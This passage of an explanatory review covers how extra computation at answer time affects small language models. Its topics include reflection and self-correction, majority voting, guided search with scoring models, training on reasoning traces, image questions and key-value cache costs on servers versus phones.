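Qwen3-8B's gain of 3.5 points looks larger as a share of its errors, equal to about a fifth of its wrong first answers. Reflection used 29 percent of the tokens. On MATH-500, the easiest set, the model's accuracy rose from 92.2 to 97.4 percent, which removed two thirds of the errors. On the much harder AIME 2024, it rose only from 81.7 to 82.1 percent. This fits the idea that reflection can fix slips but can't supply a method the model lacks. Some of the apparent repairs may be measurement errors, however. Human checkers rejected about 6 percent of the extracted answers,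 and if a correct first answer was extracted wrongly, the model would seem to have repaired it.

The comparison also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it states its first answer, so it is evidence only against long rechecking of a finished solution.

Kang and colleagues tried stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early, using two classifiers with 1.7 billion parameters each. One detected when the reasoning trace had reached an answer, and the other predicted from the question whether to allow more reflection. This shortened the trace by 24.5 percent on average, or about 3,700 tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7 to 81.8 percent. Generating those tokens on a phone would take more than a minute, so some users might accept the lower accuracy, though the phone would also have to run the classifiers.

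Although reflection repairs few mistakes, models improve when they train on examples full of it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions cut off at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest versions beat training on the shortest by 4.05 points, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Including more solutions that corrected a mistake did not make the models better at correcting their own. After a wrong answer, their next answer was right only about 4 to 6 percent of the time, regardless of the share of such solutions in the training data.

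The kind of reflection may matter more than the amount. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified individual reasoning steps and found that most double-checks after an answer were shallow. When the researchers prompted for fuller reflection, the models repaired 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed. All 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would change to wrong ones.

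### Mistakes in later solutions

Some traces go beyond rechecking and solve the whole problem again in another way. *FoE* ("forest of errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these later solutions are usually worse than the first. It compares the two in five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.5 percent of the remaining cases and repaired a wrong one in 5.4 percent. In the other 79.1 percent, both were wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 14.4, 2.9 and 82.7 percent.

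This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 67.9 to 70.8 percent. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, and a model can write a poor second solution but still return to its first answer. Both results suggest that writing a second full solution fixes few mistakes.

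Jiang and colleagues also used language models to trace which mistakes led to others. In Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2025, the first solution contained an average of 6.9 original mistakes, meaning ones that did not follow from earlier mistakes, and later solutions contained 8.1. Each original mistake also led to more follow-on mistakes in the later solutions. Correcting an original mistake slowed the growth of new mistakes, but correcting only the ones that followed from it did not.

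The researchers then told Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in its trace. When told during its first solution, the model properly corrected 67.1 percent of these mistakes. In 32.4 percent of cases, it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic. When told during later solutions, it made such false corrections in 64.2 percent of cases and refused to correct the mistake in another 31.1 percent. This may be partly because the model had by then built much more text on the early mistake. An app that interrupts faulty traces should therefore do so early.

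### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake in its own text even though it can recognise the same mistake elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting identical errors in two places: the beginning of the model's own reply and the user's message. The errors ranged from wrong answers to very simple questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in school arithmetic and real mistakes in harder mathematics. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

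blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model corrects errors equally well in the user's message and in its own reply, and a value of 1 means it corrects only the user's errors. The average over 14 models, all running without a thinking trace, was 0.645. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, in percent. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

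| Test | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| School arithmetic | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. The models could therefore already correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Model size explained little of the difference in correction rates. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 55.9 percent of the simplest errors in its own reply and Llama 3.1 8B 13.6 percent, while the much larger Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, corrected 0.4 percent.

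The blind spot arises partly because models tend to stop. A reply such as "The answer is 3." looks complete, so some models ended it there, which Tsui counted as a failure. Adding any word that forces the model to continue gives it another chance to correct the mistake. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait". Every planted answer or step was wrong, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

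Reasoning models had small blind spots or none, and Tsui attributes this to their training data. People who write example replies for a model usually write them without mistakes. In ordinary instruction data, only 5 to 10 percent of replies contained a correcting word such as "wait" or "hmm". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect, because it also rewards attempts that go wrong and then recover.

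This explanation is plausible, but counting words in datasets does not prove it. The Qwen3 results also show that training alone is not enough. With the same weights, Qwen3-14B averaged 12.1 percent with thinking off, 88.4 percent with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 84.3 percent with thinking on. The model had learned to correct itself, but with thinking off it mostly did not do so unless "Wait" was added. The reasoning models that Tsui lists have at least 12 billion parameters, so a model small enough to run on a phone might behave differently.

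A later experiment suggests that models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a wrong claim in a model's earlier reasoning and added an identical copy labelled as coming from the user, a tool or stored memory. The models then named and rejected the claim more often, by a significant 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve settings. But final answers did not improve, because the models had often silently worked out the right result even without the copy.

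This means that a trace with no visible correction is weak evidence that the model accepted the mistake, but it does not explain Tsui's results, where success required the right final answer. Each of the twelve settings had only 30 problems, and the smallest model had 12 billion parameters. Two models with reasoning turned on already rejected the claim in 53 and 77 percent of cases, and most of the new labels made little difference for them.

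### When a second pass helps

A model can also review its finished answer, which helps more on some tasks than others. Stav and colleagues found gains on logical formulas, where a model can easily check its answer, and these gains extended to several other tasks. On difficult open-ended reasoning questions, a review raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 35.3 to 47.0 percent. The types of reasoning question that language models rated as easy to check tended to gain most, and those rated as needing more reasoning also tended to gain more. Questions with neither quality, such as film recommendations, gained little or nothing.

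The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 16.5 to 23.5 percent after a review. With five options, guessing would score 20 percent, so a model that starts below that level could improve just by switching to another option.

In word games, self-review failed in two ways. Mistral Large scored almost zero at Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word, and reviewing its guesses did not help. In Codenames, where a one-word clue has to point to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower. The Wordle result may matter more for small models because it suggests that a model needs some basic ability at a task before review can help, although none of the five models in the study was small.

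Reflection worked less well on science questions. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, five models without a thinking trace worsened 342 answers by revising them and improved 233. In 69.6 percent of the worsened answers, the model had found fault with a correct solution. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where more of the original answers were correct.

The best evidence that reflection helps small models comes from asking them to reconsider only when they are uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They then ran the model again with a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". When uncertainty was high, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points, with smaller gains on crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Changes of approach that the models made without the cue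 were not reliably helpful, even when uncertainty was high. An app could use this method with little extra computation, because the software already has the token probabilities and can skip the second run when the model is confident.

### Hints that models write for themselves

To repair a solution, a model has to find where it went wrong, and small models can sometimes do this in simple cases. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one mistake in chains of arithmetic and in solved equations, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sometimes found the exact step.

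Explaining a real mistake seems to be harder. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions in arithmetic, logic and sports knowledge. After each wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the true answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that did not reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint but without the true answer.

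A good hint for the garage quote might be to add the hundreds carefully. The models' hints were often too general, illogical or empty. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than ordinary ones. Telling a model only that its answer was wrong and asking again raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average, though on slightly different models and tests. Because only wrong answers got a second try, the score could not fall, and some of both gains came from lucky guesses.

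Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot correct itself when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because writing a helpful hint without giving away the answer takes teaching skill, and a model might see its mistake but explain it badly. The average gain also covers all questions, including those the model had already answered correctly, so a gain of 4.4 points would mean repairing 44 percent of the errors for a model that started at 90 percent accuracy, but only 11 percent for one that started at 60 percent. The test also limited replies to between 256 and 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning models before they finished.

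Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem. The researchers found the same pattern in a sample of 100 cases of similar difficulty, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder questions lead to both long hints and failed retries. Hints worked much better in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where a far stronger model solved the problem before writing them. Small models used even those hints less well than larger models did, so the poor results with self-written hints probably reflect both weak explanations and difficulty using them.

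## On which tasks does extra computation help small models?

Extra computation at answer time helps small models most on mathematics and similar problems with a definite answer. It helps only if the model already succeeds in some of its attempts and the software has a good way to recognise a correct answer. It helps much less with factual recall, free-form writing and simple questions about images. In the best-known results, tiny models outscored much larger ones with help from a separate scoring model, which was often larger than the tiny model.

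### From one long trace to a guided search

If the car owner's phone can use ten times the usual computation on the garage quote, the model could either write one longer trace or make ten attempts and take a majority vote. Voting needs no judge, but the software has to find the final answer in each attempt and recognise that "$1,260" and "1260 dollars" are the same.

Best-of-N selection generates N complete attempts and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. The earlier tests on terminal tasks used this method, which *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) traces to 2021 work on school arithmetic. The verifier can be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or a model trained to score answers. A variant adds up the scores of all attempts that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest sum, so several mediocre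 solutions that agree on $1260 can beat one highly rated solution with a different answer.

Guided search uses a scoring model, called a process reward model, to rate each step before the solutions are finished. In one common form, beam search, the small model might write 16 versions of the first step. The software keeps the four with the highest scores, the small model writes four continuations of each, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search generates little text from bad openings, but it cannot return to a good opening that the scoring model rejected. Diverse verifier tree search reduces this risk by splitting the computation among several independent searches.

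### Coverage and the majority vote

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by making more than k attempts at each problem and counting the correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that were correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If 8 of 32 attempts are correct and k is 8, there are 10,518,300 possible groups, and 735,471 of them, or 7 percent, contain only wrong attempts. Pass@8 is therefore about 93 percent, although pass@1 is only 25 percent. Treating 25 percent as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 percent. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because it ignores the uncertainty in the observed rate.

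A perfect selector would achieve the 93 percent. The outcome of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread. The correct answer, which eight attempts give, loses if 12 of the 24 wrong attempts give $1160, but wins if no wrong total appears more than five times.

Voting among more attempts does not help when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 40 percent chance of giving the correct answer, $1260, and otherwise gives $1160. A vote among five attempts is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 only 15 percent, even though at least one of the 25 is almost certain to be right. If each attempt instead has a 60 percent chance of being right, voting raises accuracy to 68 percent with five attempts and 85 percent with 25.

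### Longer reasoning

Making a reasoning trace longer does not reliably improve the answer. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took five solutions to each question from several reasoning models and ranked them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. When a model solved a question in some attempts and failed in others, its correct solutions were shorter on average. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but the extra length may still not cause the errors. A model that has made a mistake may keep writing because it can't reach a sensible answer.

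The researchers also lengthened traces directly. On 90 competition problems, they removed the final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively" to make the model continue, and they did this 40 times. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the only small model in the study, fell steadily. Distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated. The small model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and in 58 percent of revisions it kept a wrong answer.

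Methods that make a model revise its answer repeatedly often get stuck. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods with three models on mathematics and games. In 53.8 percent of runs, the model settled within four rounds on a group of similar answers that it was unlikely to leave. For Granite 4.1 8B, the only small model, the average was 61 percent. Settling does no harm if the answer is correct, but in 15.4 percent of cases where two runs on the same question both settled, one had settled only on wrong answers while the other had found a correct one. Switching between two models helped runs leave these groups.

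The best trace length also depends on the model and the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares short and long traces from eight models, all with at least 32 billion parameters. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45 percent of its long traces and 22 percent of its short ones. On easy problems, it was right in 63 percent of its long traces and 75 percent of its short ones. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen, gained nothing from longer traces even on hard problems. The researchers suggest that different reinforcement learning methods explain the difference between the two models, but they did not train models to test this.

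On factual questions, longer reasoning does little to make up for missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to documents or tools. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce invented facts, and it sometimes led a model to make up details to support its first guess. This agrees with the finding that small models that lack the needed knowledge gain more from a relevant hint than from a prompt to reconsider.

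However, *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found that reasoning can help models remember even simple facts. Writing related facts can prime the right answer, and the extra tokens also let the model do more computation. The two results are compatible if a short trace is enough to recall what the model knows and further thinking doesn't help.

### Voting on mathematics and free text

Voting works well for small models on mathematics. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with up to 64 attempts per prompt. Voting raised accuracy on 50 mathematics problems by 10 to 29 points, depending on the model. These gains are slightly overstated because they use the number of attempts that worked best for each model. On a larger set of 200 problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.5 points, with a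 margin of error of 4.5 points.

The same study extended voting to free text, such as advice and explanations, which has no final answer to count. A separate program turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar replies, and returned the most typical member of the largest group. This raised GPT-4o-mini's quality ratings by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Almost all of a model's replies to a prompt fell into one group, so the program had few distinct replies to choose from.

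Instruction tuning seems to cause this sameness. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B gave varied replies, but the instruction-tuned version and the tuned 7-billion-parameter model did not. Sampling tokens more randomly increased variety but lowered quality by 0.64 points overall. The method also favours the most typical reply, which need not be the best one, and replies with the same general meaning can still differ in quality. A good judge might therefore choose better replies from the same set than this kind of vote does.

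Agarwal and colleagues compared majority voting with beam search and with keeping only the shortest or the longest of eight traces, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. By their published scores, voting was best or joint best in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test. On AIME 2024, keeping the shortest trace lowered QwQ-32B's score by only 3 points but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 90 to 40 percent. Because the best method varied so much among large models, developers would need to compare the methods again on a small one.

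Agarwal and colleagues also found that wider beam search either lowered accuracy or made no difference. Their version kept the partial solutions to which the model itself assigned the highest probability, and a model can assign high probability to its own mistakes. The finding is consistent with the successes of guided search, which uses a separate scoring model.

### A 1-billion-parameter model against a 405-billion one

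In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the most striking claim for guided search. They tested models on only two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 (500 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). The small models used best-of-N, beam search or diverse verifier tree search, usually with up to 256 attempts or parallel steps. Seven process reward models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, supplied the scores. The large models each gave a single answer per problem. The table shows accuracy in percent.

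| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | One answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Scored, usual budget | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Scored, budget of 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scored, usual budget | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One answer | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Scored, usual budget | 95.2 | 83.3 |

The 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model only on MATH-500, and only with a compute budget of 512. Its lead was four problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. On AIME 2024, it solved three problems and the larger model solved seven. The evidence for the 3-billion-parameter model is stronger because it beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both sets, but its lead on AIME was only two problems.

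The small models also relied on separate scorer models. Even a 7-billion-parameter scorer is seven times the size of the 1-billion model it assists, and it has its own training in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a 7-billion scorer with a 72-billion one raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.0 to 91.0 percent. The next table gives the best MATH-500 results that Liu and colleagues report for several models. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the errors in single answers the scored method removed.

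| Model | One answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Best scored method (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 49 |

Small models gained far more points than the largest one, but much of that difference comes from their lower starting scores. The share of errors removed varies much less with model size. It is also uneven to compare a small model that uses extra computation with a large one that doesn't, since the 72-billion-parameter model also improved with extra computation and stayed ahead. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 91.0 used the 72-billion-parameter scorer, and some of the other gains may depend on it too.

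A poor scorer can cancel the benefit. Beam search with some of the seven scorers did worse than a simple majority vote. One scorer tended to favour short solutions, including wrong ones. In another comparison, a majority vote reached 86.8 percent accuracy, while choosing the solution that a 7-billion-parameter scorer rated highest reached between 83.0 and 85.8 percent, depending on the method of combining step scores.

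The best method also depended on difficulty. For models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N did better on easy problems (those a model solves in more than half its attempts), and beam search did better on hard ones. Beam search guides these models at every step, which matters more when they rarely get a whole solution right.

If each of 256 solutions took 500 tokens, a phone writing them one after another at the 47 tokens a second quoted for Gemma 4 E2B would take 45 minutes. Running several at once would shorten the wait, but the scorer also needs time and memory. Better training can achieve similar results with less computation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 92.4 percent on MATH-500 and 63.3 percent on AIME 2024 with one answer, while Qwen2.5-7B with the 72-billion-parameter scorer reached 91.0 and 36.7 percent.

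### Which small models can learn to reason?

Training a small model on reasoning traces is another way to use more computation at answer time, because the trained model writes longer answers. To isolate the effect of these traces, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025, *When Does Reasoning Matter?*) had a large Qwen3 model answer the same questions with thinking on and off, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained raw Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on either the answers with thinking or those without, and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

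Training on reasoning data helped most on mathematics and on general questions that require a written answer. On these, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning came close to or matched a 14-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers. On general multiple-choice questions, the benefit was smaller and less consistent, and training on plain answers remained competitive for models below 1.5 billion parameters. When the training questions covered only mathematics, reasoning data began to help on mathematics at about 1.5 billion parameters, but on general multiple-choice questions only at 7 billion.

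"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning here than in Ahmed and Elafifi's study. The general open-ended group consisted of two reading-comprehension tests and IFEval, all of which have answers or rules to check against. Reasoning can therefore help on these tests even though voting fails on advice and creative writing. The group average does not show whether reasoning helped with IFEval's constraints in particular.

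A better score may not justify the extra computation. In a later version of the study, Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal computation. Plain training usually gave the best trade-off between score and computation, or close to it. Reasoning matched that trade-off only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Below that size, failed attempts produced long answers, which increased computation. A developer could often do better by choosing a larger model without reasoning, if it fits in the device's memory.

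The length of the training traces also matters. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the data had long, reflective solutions from a reasoning model, and the other had short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The table shows the eight smallest models' average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

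| Model trained | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |

All five models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and the larger ones did better with long solutions. The researchers call this the small model learnability gap. They think limited knowledge of the subject is partly responsible, because the gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised Qwen2.5-3B to 45.9 percent, better than either kind alone. But more than half of its 2.5-point lead over short solutions alone came from solving three more problems on a 40-question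 test.

This seems to conflict with Boizard and colleagues, whose 1.5-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics after training on reasoning data. The amount of data is a likely explanation, since they used 300,000 to 1.3 million examples and the other study used 7,500. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small models got much worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning data. A small model may quickly learn to copy the style of long reasoning but need far more examples to reason correctly. The two studies also used different teachers and starting models, so a direct test of this explanation would have to vary only the amount of data.

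### Questions about images

Extra computation can make small models that read images much more accurate, though again not on every task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested nine methods on 13 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy, in percent, when it answered directly and when it took a majority vote among several step-by-step solutions. WeMath tests mathematics, LogicVista tests logic, and RealWorldQA mainly tests whether a model can see where things are.

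| Model | WeMath: direct / vote | LogicVista: direct / vote | RealWorldQA: direct / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 35.5 / 64.3 | 32.6 / 46.9 | 65.1 / 64.3 |
| 4B | 58.2 / 74.3 | 40.9 / 63.0 | 71.8 / 72.6 |
| 8B | 57.8 / 76.9 | 40.6 / 61.6 | 69.5 / 72.7 |
| 32B | 66.0 / 80.4 | 44.4 / 68.8 | 77.3 / 77.9 |

According to the study, small models benefit most. This holds on WeMath, where the 2-billion-parameter model gained almost 29 points, but on LogicVista the largest of these four models gained the most and the smallest gained the least. On both reasoning tests, the 4-billion model with extra computation beat the 32-billion model when the larger model answered directly, but not when it used the same method.

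Most of the 2-billion-parameter model's gain on WeMath came from working through each problem step by step. A single step-by-step solution raised its score from 35.5 to 55.9 percent, and voting added another 8.3 points. On a data-centre processor, a direct answer took 0.1 seconds, a single step-by-step solution took 4.5 seconds, and voting took 40 seconds.

Writing a single step-by-step solution lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's RealWorldQA score by 4.5 points. The models attended to the image mainly at the start and then relied increasingly on their own text. When Sammani and colleagues removed the image from the model's memory after about 200 tokens, accuracy hardly changed. An early misreading of the image can therefore carry through a long solution uncorrected. Limiting solutions to 300 tokens lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's WeMath score by 11 points but slightly raised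 its RealWorldQA score.

Earlier studies found little or no benefit for small vision models. Sammani and colleagues found that two of the older models often ignored the request to reason and answered immediately. Prompting can make a model use more computation only if the model follows that request.

### Starting accuracy and the quality of selection

The number of problems a small model can gain from extra attempts depends on how often it succeeds in one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate coverage from selection:

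final accuracy = coverage × share of covered problems where the software picks a correct answer

The next table applies this to eight independent attempts at problems of equal difficulty. The last column shows how often the software must pick a correct answer, when at least one attempt is correct, to match the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Accuracy of one attempt (%) | Coverage with eight attempts (%) | Largest possible gain (points) | Correct selection needed to break even (%) |
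|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 57 | 47 | 18 |
| 50 | 99.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | almost 100 | 10 | 90 |

Extra attempts help most on tasks that a model solves some of the time. Eight attempts add little when the model almost never succeeds, or when it succeeds so often that there is little left to gain and the selector must be very reliable. This helps explain why small models gain so much on MATH-500, where they start at roughly 25 to 75 percent. On AIME 2024, Liu and colleagues found that more attempts greatly increased coverage for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the selected answers improved only moderately. The scorers often failed to recognise the correct solutions.

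An exact check can help a lot in programming. Yang, Li and colleagues had five inexpensive models, none of them small, write three programs each for every one of 100 tasks. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples solved 453 of the 500 combinations of model and task, compared with 376 when the same model chose. In 61 of the cases lost this way, the model returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program would have solved the task. On mathematics, which had no such tests, the model's own judgement with the same fallback solved 186 of 292 cases, while majority voting solved 182 and cost less.

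Extra attempts are harder to use when a model acts as an agent. Choosing among finished attempts worked fairly well for small models on terminal tasks, but each of those attempts began in a fresh copy of the environment. On a real phone, a failed attempt may already have sent a message or deleted a file. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore gave models only one run at each task involving several apps, and tried having the same model review the run after every two turns. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five models on these tasks, completed 48.7 percent without the reviews and 34.4 percent with them.

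## How does architecture change what extra computation buys?

Each token a model writes takes a little more work than the one before, because the model has to refer back to everything it has already written. This makes long reasoning by small models less efficient than their size suggests in a busy data centre, though the effect is weaker on a phone with one user. Several newer designs reduce this work, but most of them let a model write more in the same time without improving any single attempt. Looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, can improve a single attempt, but further loops stop helping after the first few.

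### Attention and the key-value cache

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention step. For every token, this step computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to give each one a weight, then adds up their values in proportion to those weights. This is how the figures $840 and $420 in the garage quote can influence the total the phone writes.

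The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but the cache grows with every token, and the processor has to read all of it to produce each new token.

Small models need more cache relative to their size than large models do. According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the 1.2 gigabytes its parameters take up. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes, but it needs only 8 gigabytes of cache. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameter count enlarges the cache by just 18 percent.

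Parallel attempts make this worse because each one needs its own cache. The caches for sixteen traces of 32,000 tokens take 56 gigabytes with the small model and 128 gigabytes with the large one. The small model needs about a fiftieth of the large one's memory for parameters alone, but almost a third when the sixteen caches are included.

### The Kinetics cost model

Earlier studies of test-time scaling mostly counted calculations. Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted the time a chip spends reading the cache, and converted it into an equivalent number of calculations. For N attempts at a request with a short prompt, their formula comes to roughly:

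cost ≈ 2NPL + N(r + I)DL²

Here P is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens in each attempt, and D is the size of the cache per token. The number of queries that share each cached key is r, and I is the number of calculations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one item from memory. The first term measures the work of running the parameters, and the second measures the work of attention. Doubling the length of each attempt doubles the first term and quadruples the second, while doubling the number of attempts doubles both. Once an attempt passes about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much work as running the parameters, by this count.

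This changes which model makes better use of a given amount of compute. If compute per token depended only on parameter count, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model would take about as much compute as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one, and 24,000 tokens is enough for the smaller model to finish most tasks. When the squared term dominates, the same compute gives the smaller model only about 9,000 tokens.

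Sadhukhan and colleagues then looked for the most accurate Qwen3 model at each budget, using competition mathematics and 50 programming problems. Below about 14 billion parameters, a larger budget was better spent on a larger model than on longer traces or more attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion models even at budgets that gave less than 40 percent accuracy. For the distilled DeepSeek models, the threshold was 7 billion. Choosing models this way achieved a given accuracy with as little as a third of the budget.

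These thresholds are approximate because each family comes in only a few sizes. For Qwen3, the true threshold could be anywhere between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The distilled DeepSeek models in the test derive from Qwen2.5, whose cache shrinks faster as models get smaller, which may partly explain their lower threshold.

The cost model also assumes conditions that don't hold on a phone. It uses the specifications of Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, and assumes that the server handles many requests at once. One reading of the parameters then serves all of those requests, so the formula omits it. For repeated attempts, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect method for selecting the right answer. This probably favours small models, which rely more on extra attempts, so a realistic selector could make them look even worse on a server.

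### One user on a phone

On a phone, the processor has to read the parameters again for every token, and each read serves only one user. Sadhukhan and colleagues, who did not measure a phone, acknowledge that these reads can dominate in local use, that small models may suit it better, and that their findings may not fully apply there.

Going by their memory figures, over a 32,000-token trace with the cache half full on average, Qwen3-0.6B would read about 3 gigabytes for each token and Qwen3-32B about 68, a ratio of 23. On a server that spreads the reading of parameters across thousands of requests, only the caches matter, and the ratio falls to 2.3. So the small model keeps much more of its advantage when it serves one person. Apps usually compress the parameters, however, which makes the cache a larger share of the total unless they compress it too.

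By the same arithmetic, several short attempts require less reading from memory than one long trace with the same total length. Suppose a phone runs Qwen3-0.6B on eight attempts of 2,000 tokens in parallel. At each step it reads the parameters once and all eight caches, about 2.1 gigabytes on average, and produces eight tokens. A single trace of 16,000 tokens also requires about 2.1 gigabytes per step but produces only one token, so it reads eight times as much data for the same amount of text. The saving depends on the processor keeping up with eight calculations at once, and it helps only on tasks where voting or another way of choosing an answer works.

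Memory capacity sets a firmer limit. Four traces of 32,000 tokens would take 14 gigabytes of cache, which together with the parameters would nearly fill a phone's 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Reading only part of the cache

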